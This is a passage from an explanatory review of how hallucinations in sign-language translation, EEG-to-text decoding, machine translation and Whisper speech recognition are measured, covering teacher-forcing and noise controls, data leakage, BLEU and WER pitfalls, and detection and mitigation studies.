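The slides go further and describe the effect of gloss-free training as formally proven. The proof assumes that gloss-free training makes weak use of the video more common, that weak use makes hallucination more likely, and that gloss-free training affects hallucination in no other way. The difference in hallucination rates is then the difference in how common weak use is, multiplied by the amount weak use raises the chance of hallucination. Suppose 50% of a gloss-free system's words make weak use of the video, compared with 30% of a gloss-based system's, and weak use raises the chance of hallucination from 20% to 60%. The gloss-free rate is then higher by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but the proof assumes the claim that needs evidence.

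### Forcing the opening words

Hamidullah and colleagues also made both systems begin their translations with words the signer had not expressed, then let them continue. If a system relies mainly on its own text, a false opening should make the rest of the sentence depart from the video. Their main example is "ab den", German for "from the", as in "from the afternoon hours". The gloss-free system continued the phrase fluently, while the gloss-based system broke off and returned to the signed content.

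The two outputs in the main text translate different videos. The appendix contains results for the same three videos, paraphrased here in English:

| Reference | Gloss-free system, after "ab den" | Gloss-based system, after "ab den" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and snow ease in the Alps during the night | afternoon hours, rain or snow eases in the Alps | rain and snowfall ease in the Alps during the day |
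| Rain in the north on Thursday, sun and cloud in the south | Thursdays, rain on the coasts, sun and cloud, beware of ice | on Thursday, rain in the north-west, sun and cloud |
| A strong low brings heavy snow from the morning hours, with some freezing rain | afternoon hours, a low arrives with heavy snow and freezing rain | a strong low brings heavy snow and freezing rain from early tomorrow |

The gloss-based system started a new sentence each time, as in the ungrammatical "ab den ein kräftiges tief" ("from the a strong low"). The gloss-free system tried to complete the phrase. Even so, the team marked both systems as fooled by the opening in the same two cases, the Alps and the Thursday forecast. With another opening, "am tag" ("during the day"), they marked the gloss-free system as fooled in all six printed cases and the gloss-based system in none. Those cases used different videos for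 the two systems, so the opening may have been harder to reconcile with the signing in some cases than in others.

The gloss-free system used some of the signing. It kept the Alps, the snow and the freezing rain, and mainly got the time wrong. The storm forecast is the most informative case, although the team did not count the system as fooled there. The reference translation contains "ab den morgenstunden" ("from the morning hours"), so the system could have completed the forced opening fluently and correctly. Instead it wrote "afternoon hours", as it had for the Alps.

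The gloss-based system's abrupt restarts could occur because the video guides it more strongly, or because its language model is worse at continuing the sentence grammatically. Either would weaken the influence of the forced words.

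## Text decoded from brain recordings: models that score as well on noise

Hamidullah and colleagues tested translation models by making their output start with the wrong words. Researchers who decode text from brain recordings have often instead given their models the correct preceding words throughout the test. In one widely used model, this raised BLEU-1, which counts only single-word matches, from about 14 to 39. The model scored just as high when random numbers replaced the recordings.

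### From reading to EEG features

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the usual task, a person reads a sentence during the recording, and a model generates text from the recording that should match the sentence. The long-term aim is to help people who cannot speak or move, although they would need a system that decodes what they want to say rather than what they read.

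Much of this research uses ZuCo, a dataset of EEG and eye-tracking recordings from people reading English sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists 12 readers and 1,107 sentences for ZuCo 1.0, and 18 readers and 739 sentences for ZuCo 2.0. The eye tracker records when the reader looked at each word, so researchers can split the EEG recording into segments for each word. They usually represent each word with 840 numbers, which are the signal strengths in eight frequency bands at each of 105 electrodes.

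These numbers contain little information about any single word. *EEGHyena2* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) analysed about 166,000 words from the 30 readers. On average, content words and function words produced different EEG responses between 90 and 290 milliseconds after the eyes reached the word, but the difference was weak in single words. Responses to neighbouring words also overlap, because readers typically moved on after about 300 milliseconds. Readers skipped 46% of the function words, so there is no recording for those words. Even a good decoder would therefore have to supply many function words from its language prior.

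Many later systems build on a model that Wang and Ji published in 2022. Its encoder is a six-layer Transformer, and its decoder comes from BART, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. The decoder could therefore write fluent English before it received any EEG.

### Correct words supplied during the test

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier studies had often kept teacher forcing switched on during evaluation. The evaluation then works as follows:

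1. The model receives the recording and predicts the first word.
2. The program saves this prediction but gives the model the correct first word, whatever it predicted.
3. The model predicts the second word from the recording and the correct first word, and so on to the end of the sentence.
4. The program joins the saved predictions and compares them with the reference.

One reference in the test set is "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." With teacher forcing, the model's output was "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one." The predictions appear to line up with the reference like this:

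| Correct words supplied | Next correct word | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It's not a particularly | good | good |
| It's not a particularly good | film | movie |
| It's not a particularly good film, | but | but |
| … but neither | is | is |
| … but neither is it a | monsterous | bad |

Anyone who knows English could guess "good" after "not a particularly", or "is" after "but neither". The wrong guess "movie" does not affect later predictions, because the model receives "film" before it makes the next one. The supplied words also keep the output close to the length of the reference, which avoids the brevity penalty. A second model, which Jo and colleagues trained and tested on random numbers, produced the same string.

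Without teacher forcing, the model trained on EEG produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" for this film review. The model trained on noise produced a sentence about a man's education at the University of Virginia. Both sentences are fluent but have nothing to do with the review. Jo and colleagues found that outputs often began with "He was", a natural opening for the biographies among ZuCo's Wikipedia sentences.

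### Four combinations of EEG and noise

Jo and colleagues tested Wang and Ji's model and two variants that replaced BART with other pretrained language models, Pegasus and T5. They trained each model once on EEG and once on random numbers, then tested both trained versions on both kinds of input. Training on noise is a cleaner control than replacing the input only at test time, because the model has learned to write text from that kind of input. The noise-trained model's score on noise is therefore a good estimate of the no-input score.

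The table gives BLEU-1 scores on three reading tasks from ZuCo 1.0, combined. "EEG → noise" means the model was trained on EEG and tested on noise.

| | EEG → EEG | EEG → noise | Noise → EEG | Noise → noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, teacher forcing | 39.31 | 39.34 | 39.67 | 39.69 |
| Pegasus, teacher forcing | 38.18 | 38.30 | 39.10 | 39.17 |
| T5, teacher forcing | 43.50 | 43.53 | 43.47 | 43.63 |
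| BART, own words | 13.69 | 13.87 | 14.05 | 14.22 |
| Pegasus, own words | 8.47 | 8.58 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| T5, own words | 16.64 | 15.42 | 15.95 | 15.54 |

With teacher forcing, the differences within each row are negligible, and the highest score in every row belongs to a model trained and tested on noise. Standard BLEU also differs little: BART scored 7.27 with EEG throughout and 7.12 with noise throughout. When BART had to continue from its own words, its standard BLEU was 0.32 with EEG and 0.39 with noise. Teacher forcing multiplied BART's BLEU-1 by almost three and, with EEG, its standard BLEU by more than twenty.

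Only the last row shows a difference that might reflect some use of the EEG. The T5 model trained on EEG lost 1.2 points when noise replaced the test recordings, and 1.1 points on a second combination of reading tasks. The two T5 models trained on noise, which cannot have learned anything from EEG, also scored differently on the two inputs. One scored 0.4 points higher on EEG, and the other scored 0.4 points higher on noise. Jo and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so a small real effect is possible but unproven.

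Comparing only EEG → EEG with noise → noise can wrongly suggest that a model benefits from the recordings. On the second combination, without teacher forcing, Pegasus scored 10.57 when trained and tested on EEG, and 9.08 when trained and tested on noise. But the model trained on EEG scored even higher, 11.14, when tested on noise, so its advantage must have come from some other difference between the two trained models.

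Jo and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the development set, so these failures occurred without selecting checkpoints by BLEU. They show that these models gained little or nothing from EEG, not that EEG contains no information about the words. An extended version in Scientific Reports, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), also found that many models perform about as well on noise as on EEG, or better.

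Other researchers have confirmed parts of the result. A project report from HKHLR, a high-performance computing centre in the German state of Hesse, describes an attempt to replicate published sentence-level scores. The attempt succeeded only with teacher forcing. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) added five models to the three that Jo and colleagues had tested on ZuCo. Two of the five, BELT and DeWave, were designed for this task. With teacher forcing, BELT had a BLEU-1 of 42.04 on EEG and 42.16 on noise, and DeWave had 41.25 and 41.62.

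### The same sentences through different readers

A model can also get the correct text from its training data. Several people read each ZuCo sentence, so randomly splitting the recordings can put one person's reading of a sentence in the training set and another's in the test set. The model can then recall the sentence instead of decoding it. Reserving some readers for the test set does not solve the problem, because they read the same sentences as everyone else.

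In *Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2023) found this text leakage on ZuCo whether they split the recordings at random or by reader. They propose a method that keeps both the people and the sentences in the test set out of the training set, but it discards some recordings. Jo and colleagues split their data by unique sentences, so repeated sentences do not explain their results.

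The clearest measurements of the effect come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Yin and colleagues trained a model called UniCoRN on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, dividing the data differently each time.

| Division of the data | People in both sets | Texts in both sets | BLEU after 20 epochs | BLEU after 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
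| At random | Yes | Yes | 47.88 | 48.44 |
| By person | No | Yes | 21.00 | 27.56 |
| By listening task | Yes | No | 1.66 | 1.66 |

The model did far better with new people and familiar texts than with familiar people and new texts. Training for ten more epochs helped only when the test texts were also in the training data, which suggests that the model was memorising them.

A model that scores well on familiar texts may still be using the recording, since it needs some cue to recall the right passage. With teacher forcing, the first few correct words could be enough. Without it, the cue must come from the recording, perhaps because the recording resembles another listener's response to the same passage. The model would then be using the recording, but, as with the repeated sentences in CSL-Daily, this would not show that it can decode new text.

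This distinction matters for some very high published scores. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* lists BLEU scores of 83.75 for the NeuSpeech system and 88.55 for BrainECHO on EEG from participants who were not in the training data, compared with 1.44 for Wang and Ji's model. Such high scores are much easier to explain if the new participants heard the same passages as the training participants.

The outputs printed in *NeuSpeech* (2024) are at least partly consistent with recall of known sentences. For one Dutch sentence about fruity drinks at a party, the model predicted every word correctly. For another, about a company celebrating its tenth anniversary, it produced a fluent sentence about a skinny drunk avoiding a bouncer. A system that retrieves stored sentences would make this kind of error when it picked the wrong one. But some other outputs were ungrammatical mixtures, so the system did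 more than retrieve complete sentences.

### A benchmark with repeated recordings

Zhang and colleagues accept that existing models fail the noise test on ZuCo, but they blame the dataset. EEG from the same person changes between days, and even between trials, because of fatigue, attention and small movements of the electrodes. ZuCo has no recordings of the same person reading the same sentence in different sessions. In their view, a model therefore can't learn to separate the signal related to the sentence from variation related to the day of recording.

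The new dataset, COFETT, has two participants, selected from seven volunteers by a test of attention. In each trial, the participant read a Chinese sentence word by word and then silently recalled it, and the models used the EEG from the recall. In the first four of the eight recording days, each participant recalled every sentence four times. In the last four, they recalled each sentence in a different, smaller set sixteen times. Based on the number of trials, this smaller set had 252 sentences.

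In the "decoding without teacher forcing" that Zhang and colleagues report, the models convert the EEG into a vector, not text. The score is the correlation between this vector and one that a language model computes from the correct sentence. The next table gives the correlations, multiplied by 100, for four of the eight models.

| | ZuCo, EEG | ZuCo, noise | COFETT, EEG | COFETT, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
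| BART model | 5.98 | 5.96 | 14.92 | 5.96 |
| T5 | 7.21 | 6.31 | 16.88 | 6.31 |
| EEG-Conformer | 1.97 | 1.44 | 9.13 | 1.44 |
| EEGPT | 7.04 | 6.51 | 17.13 | 6.51 |

On COFETT, all eight models scored much higher with EEG than with noise. This would be good evidence that they used the recordings if the noise scores were reliable, but each model's noise score on COFETT equals its noise score on ZuCo to two decimal places. The noise scores for ordinary BLEU are also identical. Separate experiments should not agree this closely, because the two datasets contain different sentences in different languages. When Zhang and colleagues removed the repetitions from COFETT, the BLEU-1 scores with EEG also came within 0.02 points of the ZuCo scores for all eight models. The paper does not explain these matches, so it is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues ran a separate noise control on COFETT.

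Even taken at face value, the results are for sentences that also appeared in training. In the experiment on the amount of training data, the test set was the last two repetitions of each sentence, and the training data came from earlier repetitions of the same sentences. Performance improved as the training set covered more of the test sentences, but adding recordings of other sentences did not help. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in subject matter, but a model that had only learned to recognise particular sentences would behave the same way.

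When the models generated text, the advantage of EEG over noise almost disappeared. With the repeated recordings, EEGPT scored a BLEU-1 of 16.23 on EEG and 16.04 on noise, and the BART model scored 14.36 and 14.18.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of recordings directly, without a decoder. On one measure of similarity, two recordings of the same person on different days averaged 18.27 if the sentence was the same and 17.70 if it was different. Two recordings made close together averaged 21.48 even when the sentences differed. The time of recording affected similarity several times as much as the sentence did. For recordings from different people, similarity was slightly higher when the sentences differed, which suggests differences this small may be due to chance.

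The team estimates that it would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence to reach a correlation close to that between translations in different languages. The estimate extends a straight line from a correlation of 0.17 to one of 0.85, far beyond the 16 repetitions they recorded. Each further repetition usually removes less noise from the average, so even 700 may be too few.

### Newer systems tested on noise

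In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a noise test on their new system, SemKey, and two earlier ones, Wang and Ji's model and GLIM, all without teacher forcing. SemKey first predicts the sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from the EEG. It adds these predictions to the prompt of a language model, which also receives the EEG vectors through attention. The team measured 24-way accuracy, which is how often an output was closer in meaning to its own reference than to any of 23 other sentences. Guessing gives 4.2%.

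| | 24-way accuracy with EEG | Content words recalled with EEG | Content words recalled with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ji's model | 4.17% | 2.04% | 2.04% |
| GLIM | 10.74% | 1.24% | 0.56% |
| SemKey | 16.24% | 2.71% | 0.04% |

Wang and Ji's model fails completely because it produced the same sentence for every recording. GLIM lost some accuracy on noise but still wrote fluent sentences beginning with "He was". SemKey passes in the sense that its output became gibberish. However, the noise replaced the EEG only at test time, so SemKey may have produced gibberish partly because it had not been trained on noise. Giving SemKey the same reader's EEG for a different sentence would be a stricter test.

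SemKey's outputs also contain very few of the right words. SemKey recalled 2.71% of the content words, 0.67 percentage points more than a model that always writes the same sentence. Its 24-way accuracy is well above chance, but recognizing broad categories could explain much of it. If you could tell from an output only whether the sentence came from a film review or a biography, the expected accuracy would be about 2/24, or 8.3%. If you could also tell whether the sentiment was neutral, there would be four groups and the accuracy could reach 16.7%, slightly more than SemKey achieved.

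SemKey could also identify the category without decoding any words. Its encoder receives a label for the reader and the dataset along with the EEG. The normal-reading sentences in ZuCo 2.0 all come from Wikipedia, so for those recordings the label is enough to rule out a film review. Wang and colleagues report 83.5% accuracy in predicting the topic and give chance as 50%. But about three quarters of the recordings in Jo and colleagues' version of the data are of Wikipedia sentences. With a similar mix, a model that always answered "Wikipedia" would be right about 75% of the time.

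BLEU gave a misleading ranking of the three systems. When Wang and colleagues scored them against the original sentences, the model that wrote the same sentence every time had the highest BLEU-1, at 11.90, ahead of SemKey at 8.98 and GLIM at 7.84. When they added paraphrases to the references, as earlier work had done, GLIM led with 26.3 because the extra references gave its generic sentences more chances to match.

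*Brain-CLIPLM* describes a control that tests the EEG's contribution more directly. The system extracts a few keywords from the recording, and a language model reconstructs the sentence from them. Reconstruction was better with keywords from the EEG than with random keywords, but worse than with the true ones. The language model was available in every condition, so the improvement over random keywords is evidence of some sentence-specific information in the EEG. But the system only had to recover sentences from a fixed pool.

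Removing teacher forcing does not by itself show that a system uses the EEG. *Guiding LLMs to decode text via aligning semantics in EEG signals* (2026) describes a system that works without the correct preceding words. A language model generates about 300 candidates for each position, and the EEG determines which one the system chooses. Zhou and Liu object that the EEG can then select only among words the language model already rates as likely. Their own system scores candidate words and parts of speech from the EEG before the language model evaluates them in context. Its BLEU-1 was 21.4, against 21.3 for the earlier system. These scores do not show which design makes better use of the EEG, because the language model could account for a different share of each score.

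## Machine translation and speech recognition: rare outputs detached from the source

Unlike the EEG models, established translation and speech recognition systems only occasionally produce output unrelated to their input. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes such outputs in translation as rare and hard to observe in clean data. Their rarity makes them hard to measure, because a few completely wrong outputs barely change an average over thousands.

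### What a 1% failure rate does to a score

Suppose a translation system scores 34 BLEU when every output depends on its source. Then let a share h of the outputs become detached, with the usual length but no words in common with their references. Each of the four precisions falls from pₙ to (1 − h)pₙ, and the brevity penalty stays the same, so

BLEU with detached outputs = (1 − h) · BLEU without them

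With h = 0.01, the score falls from 34 to 33.66. The real loss would be smaller, because a detached output usually matches a few function words. The loss is less than the half-point margin of error that Hamidullah and colleagues calculated for their How2Sign scores. A system that never produced detached outputs but scored 33.5 because its wording was plainer would rank lower.

Speech recognition researchers mainly use the word error rate (WER), for which lower is better:

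WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose a test set has 1,000 recordings of twelve words each, and a system makes 600 errors, for a WER of 5%. If ten transcripts each gain an invented sentence of twelve words, the 120 extra words raise the WER to 6%, the same increase that 120 misspelled names would cause.

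However, WER has no upper limit. If one of those transcripts repeated a word 3,000 times, the WER would rise by another 25 points. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found this effect in a Malay version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Its WER on Malaysian speech was 60.7%, but 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips in which it wrote the same token six or more times in a row. A few long loops can therefore inflate the average WER, while a short invented sentence barely changes it.

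### Translations that change when one word is added

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of ungrounded translation. A detached output is fluent but completely inadequate. For a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls, one of the paper's models produced "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory output is also inadequate but repeats word sequences. A sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas was translated as a rambling statement that "the us" had "been in" a series of things.

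To study such rare outputs, researchers first looked for ways to provoke them. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (cited elsewhere as Lee et al.) made small changes to the source sentence. According to *Hallucination*, a blog summary of the paper, the team took sentences that the model translated acceptably and inserted a single common, rare or punctuation token at the beginning, near the end or in the middle. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it had almost no words in common with the old one.

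According to the summary, this worked for 73% of the sentences when a recurrent model used greedy search and for 48% when it used beam search. A very small Transformer failed 15% of the time on average. These figures measure how easily a deliberate search can find a failure, so they are weak evidence of how often users would encounter one. Adding altered copies of the training sentences was the most effective remedy, but it helped mainly against the types of tokens and positions that the model had trained on.

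Raunak and colleagues proposed that the most vulnerable sentences are those a model has memorised. They trained ten Transformers on random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. For each pair, they compared translations by models that had trained on it with translations by models that had not. A large difference in overlap with the reference meant that the models had memorised the pair instead of learning something general enough to translate it.

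They then inserted each of 30 common tokens at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 others chosen at random. At least one insertion produced a hallucination for 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones. When they instead defined memorisation by exact matches with the reference, the counts were 8 for the memorised sentences and 4 for the random ones.

These sentences might be fragile because they are unusual, whether or not the model has memorised them. A sentence can have a high memorisation score only if models that haven't seen it translate it badly, so the method selects unusual sentences, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" ("gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble") and a line of arithmetic. Comparing memorised sentences with equally unusual ones that the model had not seen would separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of being unusual.

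### Mismatched training pairs

Some failures occur even when the source is unchanged. Large translation datasets come from automatic searches for matching texts on the web, which sometimes pair a sentence with the wrong translation. Raunak and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the resulting dataset, in four patterns. They then translated 21 further sentences and checked the outputs by hand.

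| Mismatched pairs added | BLEU on the ordinary test set | Translations of the 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, different targets | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations |
| Different sources, 21 repeated targets | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, mostly copies of training targets |
| The 21 sentences as sources, different targets | 34.03 | 16 oscillatory outputs |
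| The 21 sentences as sources, each with one wrong target | 33.89 | The wrong target every time |

In the second and third rows, the 21 sentences did not appear in the training data, so the bad pairs had damaged the translation of new sentences. The type of damage depended on the pattern of the bad pairs. If many different sources share a few targets, the model learns these targets as stock phrases. If one source has a thousand unrelated targets, no single continuation is right, and the model tends to loop. From English to German, the results were similar but hallucinations were less frequent.

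The problem was almost invisible in the ordinary BLEU score. The model with the highest score wrote repetitive nonsense for 16 of the 21 sentences. Its lead of 0.38 over the clean model may be due to chance, but anyone choosing by BLEU would have picked it. One reason the score hid the problem is that the ordinary test set came from the same collection of talks as the good training pairs, whereas the mismatched pairs and the 21 sentences came from a different collection. The models may have learned to translate talks correctly and to write something unrelated for the other kind of text.

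These errors can also spread to later models through distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. When Raunak and colleagues used the model with 21 repeated targets to retranslate its clean training sentences, their automatic detector flagged 688 outputs, compared with 120 from the clean model and 41 of the original human translations.

### Unfamiliar subjects and exposure bias

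A model can also produce output unrelated to a correct, unaltered source when the subject differs from its training data. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Wang and Sennrich trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on medical texts, software texts, laws, the Koran and subtitles. Human judges counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1 to 2% for medical texts and 33 to 35% for the other subjects. Given a Koran verse that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, one model produced "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning on a medicine leaflet.

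Wang and Sennrich suspected that hallucinations came from exposure bias, in which a model trained on correct preceding words relies too much on its own mistaken ones. To test this, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words of the correct translation and to those of a random medical sentence of the same length. For source sentences on unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, both were about equally probable, so the search was unlikely to discard a hallucination because of its wrong beginning.

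Their remedy was minimum risk training. The model generates several complete translations of a source sentence, and training minimises

risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Here ỹ is one of the model's own translations, P(ỹ | x) is its probability relative to the others, and Δ(ỹ, y) is one minus its smoothed BLEU score against the reference y. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.6 and a BLEU of 0.7, and a detached one has a probability of 0.4 and a BLEU of 0.05. The risk is 0.6 · 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.95 = 0.56. Moving 0.2 of the probability from the detached candidate to the other lowers the risk to 0.43.

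The next table gives results for the unfamiliar subjects from two starting models, one of them trained with label smoothing.

| | Hallucinations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 35% | 9.7 |
| The same, after minimum risk training | 29% | 10.2 |
| With label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 |
| The same, after minimum risk training | 26% | 12.0 |

BLEU on medical texts hardly changed, so an ordinary test set would have shown no benefit. About four fifths of the hallucinations remained, which suggests that exposure bias is at most part of the cause. Even the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of exposure bias, because minimum risk training both has the model continue from its own words and scores the whole sentence instead of each word.

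BLEU and the hallucination rate sometimes rose together. In all four models, changing from greedy search to a beam of four raised BLEU by 0.6 to 1.1 points (for example, from 10.6 to 11.2) and the hallucination rate by 2 to 7 percentage points. Choosing the beam size by BLEU would therefore have led to more detached translations. A larger beam is more likely to keep a detached sentence despite its improbable opening words.

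### Detecting detachment from the source's contribution

If a translation is detached, the source should have contributed little to it. Voita and colleagues had measured this contribution with artificially disturbed translations. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on hallucinations that arose without any disturbance. They used ALTI+, a method from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022). In each layer, ALTI+ expresses a vector as a sum of transformed input vectors and calculates how much each one contributes. Combining the layers gives the source's percentage contribution to each output token, and the detector averages these percentages over the sentence. Unlike a counterfactual margin, this doesn't require running the decoder again with another input.

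The test data came from a model that had translated 1.8 million German sentences into English. Ten automatic methods picked out suspicious translations, and professional annotators judged 3,415 of them. Even in this selection, only 323 (9.5%) were hallucinations. Another 1,044 contained less serious errors, and the rest were correct.

Dale and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the hallucinations, then counted how many of the outputs it flagged were hallucinations. LaBSE, one of the detectors, is a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences in different languages.

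| | Correct alarms, all hallucinations | Correct alarms, fully detached outputs |
|---|---|---|
| chrF, an overlap score computed with the reference | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Average log probability of the translation | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| Similarity of source and translation (LaBSE) | 25.9% | 70.3% |

For fully detached outputs, source contribution was more than twice as precise as the model's own confidence and almost as good as the external model. The overlap score was much worse, with five out of six alarms false, even though it was computed against the correct translation.

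Across all hallucinations, source contribution was barely better than flagging every translation, which would be right 9.5% of the time. Averaging over tokens is a likely reason. If the source contributes 50% to nine tokens and 10% to one invented name, the average is still 46%. The average also doesn't show which source words contributed. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) reports that the pattern of contributions across the source sentence is a better warning sign than the balance between source and target. In ordinary use, where hallucinations are much rarer than in this selection, a larger share of any detector's flags would be wrong.

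Large language models now also translate, and their hallucinations need to be measured separately for the same reason. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of source sentences whose translations score above a threshold on an automatic detector. The detector needs no reference translations, so researchers can run it on enough text to find rare failures. The same experiments measure general translation quality with three COMET models, neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Dale and colleagues had found that older COMET models did not separate hallucinations from milder errors, so a good quality score cannot replace the hallucination rate. The rate depends on the detector and its threshold, so rates from different detectors are not comparable.

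### Invented passages in Whisper's transcripts

Whisper has an encoder and a decoder, like the translation systems above. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested it on nearly 40 hours of English interviews with 437 people. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury that often makes speech slow, with long pauses. The team split the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and transcribed them with OpenAI's online service in April and May 2023.

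Invented passages usually changed from one run to the next, unlike correct ones. The team therefore looked for transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because this method could not detect inventions that were identical in both runs.

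The rest of the transcript was often accurate, which makes the invented part easy to believe. One speaker said Cinderella danced with the prince, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Another said a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper continued with a story in which he killed a number of people. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained invented text that Koenecke and colleagues considered harmful. 19% had violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% had invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% had false authority, such as a made-up website or the language of a video presenter.

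The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues attribute this difference partly to pauses. On average, 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, however, segments with invented text were only slightly more non-vocal than other segments (42.4% compared with 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% compared with 15.4% for the control group).

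Their regression, which also accounts for age, the number of words and other factors, gives a similar result. Increasing the non-vocal share from 15% to 41% multiplies the estimated odds of invented text by about 1.3, with a wide margin of error. Pauses may therefore explain part of the difference between the groups, but they only weakly predict whether a single recording will produce invented text.

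When the team transcribed the 187 segments again in December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of them. Chance alone cannot explain the fall, since Whisper had invented text for 125 of the segments in both April and May. OpenAI had updated Whisper in November. The team also tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies on the same segments, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them. A fair comparison would also have looked for segments on which the other services failed.

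### Why silence becomes "thank you for watching"

The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. WER can't be calculated for such a recording because N is zero, so researchers count how often the system outputs any text. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) defines the hallucination rate this way.

Published hallucination rates for Whisper large-v3 vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3% from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% on their own test set in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). Zolkepli tested 42 clips of room noise and found words in 61.9% of the transcripts, but every transcript contained some output, even if only a full stop. The rate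 can change with the choice of sounds, the search settings and what counts as output.

Much of the invented text consists of stock phrases. Besides "thank you for watching", Zolkepli lists its Malay equivalent and the Russian for "to be continued". These phrases are typical of online videos, so they may come from subtitled videos in the training data. Some of those videos would end with music or silence while the subtitle thanked the viewer, and the model would learn to transcribe silence as "thank you for watching". The same pattern, many different sources paired with a few repeated targets, made Raunak and colleagues' translation models copy those targets.

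The evidence for this cause is circumstantial. Koenecke and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, but those reports describe how the transcripts were used and don't establish what Whisper was trained on. A language prior could also produce these phrases without mismatched pairs, because they are frequent and can stand alone. To settle the question, researchers would need to count how often the phrases accompany audio without speech in Whisper's training data, or train two models that differ only in whether such pairs are present.

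Ordinary test sets rarely expose the problem because their recordings contain speech throughout. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which Whisper repeated itself or wrote words where a speech detector found no voice. Whisper did one or the other on 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of unedited YouTube audio, but on only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, whose podcasts and YouTube videos are already cut into segments of speech.

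### Newer recognisers and repairs

Speech recognizers other than OpenAI's Whisper also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which concerns the recognition of whispered speech, tested newer systems on a set of noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of them, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, but its developers assembled the test set, which gave it an advantage in this comparison.

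One fix is to train the model on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. The Malaysian company Mesolitica did this with its versions of Whisper. Zolkepli found that such training can make a model omit real speech as well. He therefore trained Whisper large-v3 on silence, music and noise together with synthetic recordings of a voice actually saying the stock phrases, such as "thank you for watching".

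The table compares his best model with one that had the same settings but no synthetic phrases. The first column covers 4,421 real recordings without speech.

| | Words written without speech | Spoken stock phrases recovered | WER, clear English speech | Character errors, average of 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Mesolitica's turbo version | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% | 168% |
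| Large-v3, trained without the phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Large-v3, trained with the phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

The synthetic phrases clearly helped the model keep real speech. In 31 of 33 pairs of training runs, they also lowered the rate at which it wrote words when there was no speech. The best model belongs to one of the two exceptions, in which that rate rose from 15.0% to 47.8%. It is best only as a compromise between keeping real speech and not writing words where there is none, and it transcribes other languages less accurately than the original. The original's 99.9% is partly due to Zolkepli's choice of recordings, many of which he had collected because large-v3 wrote words over them.

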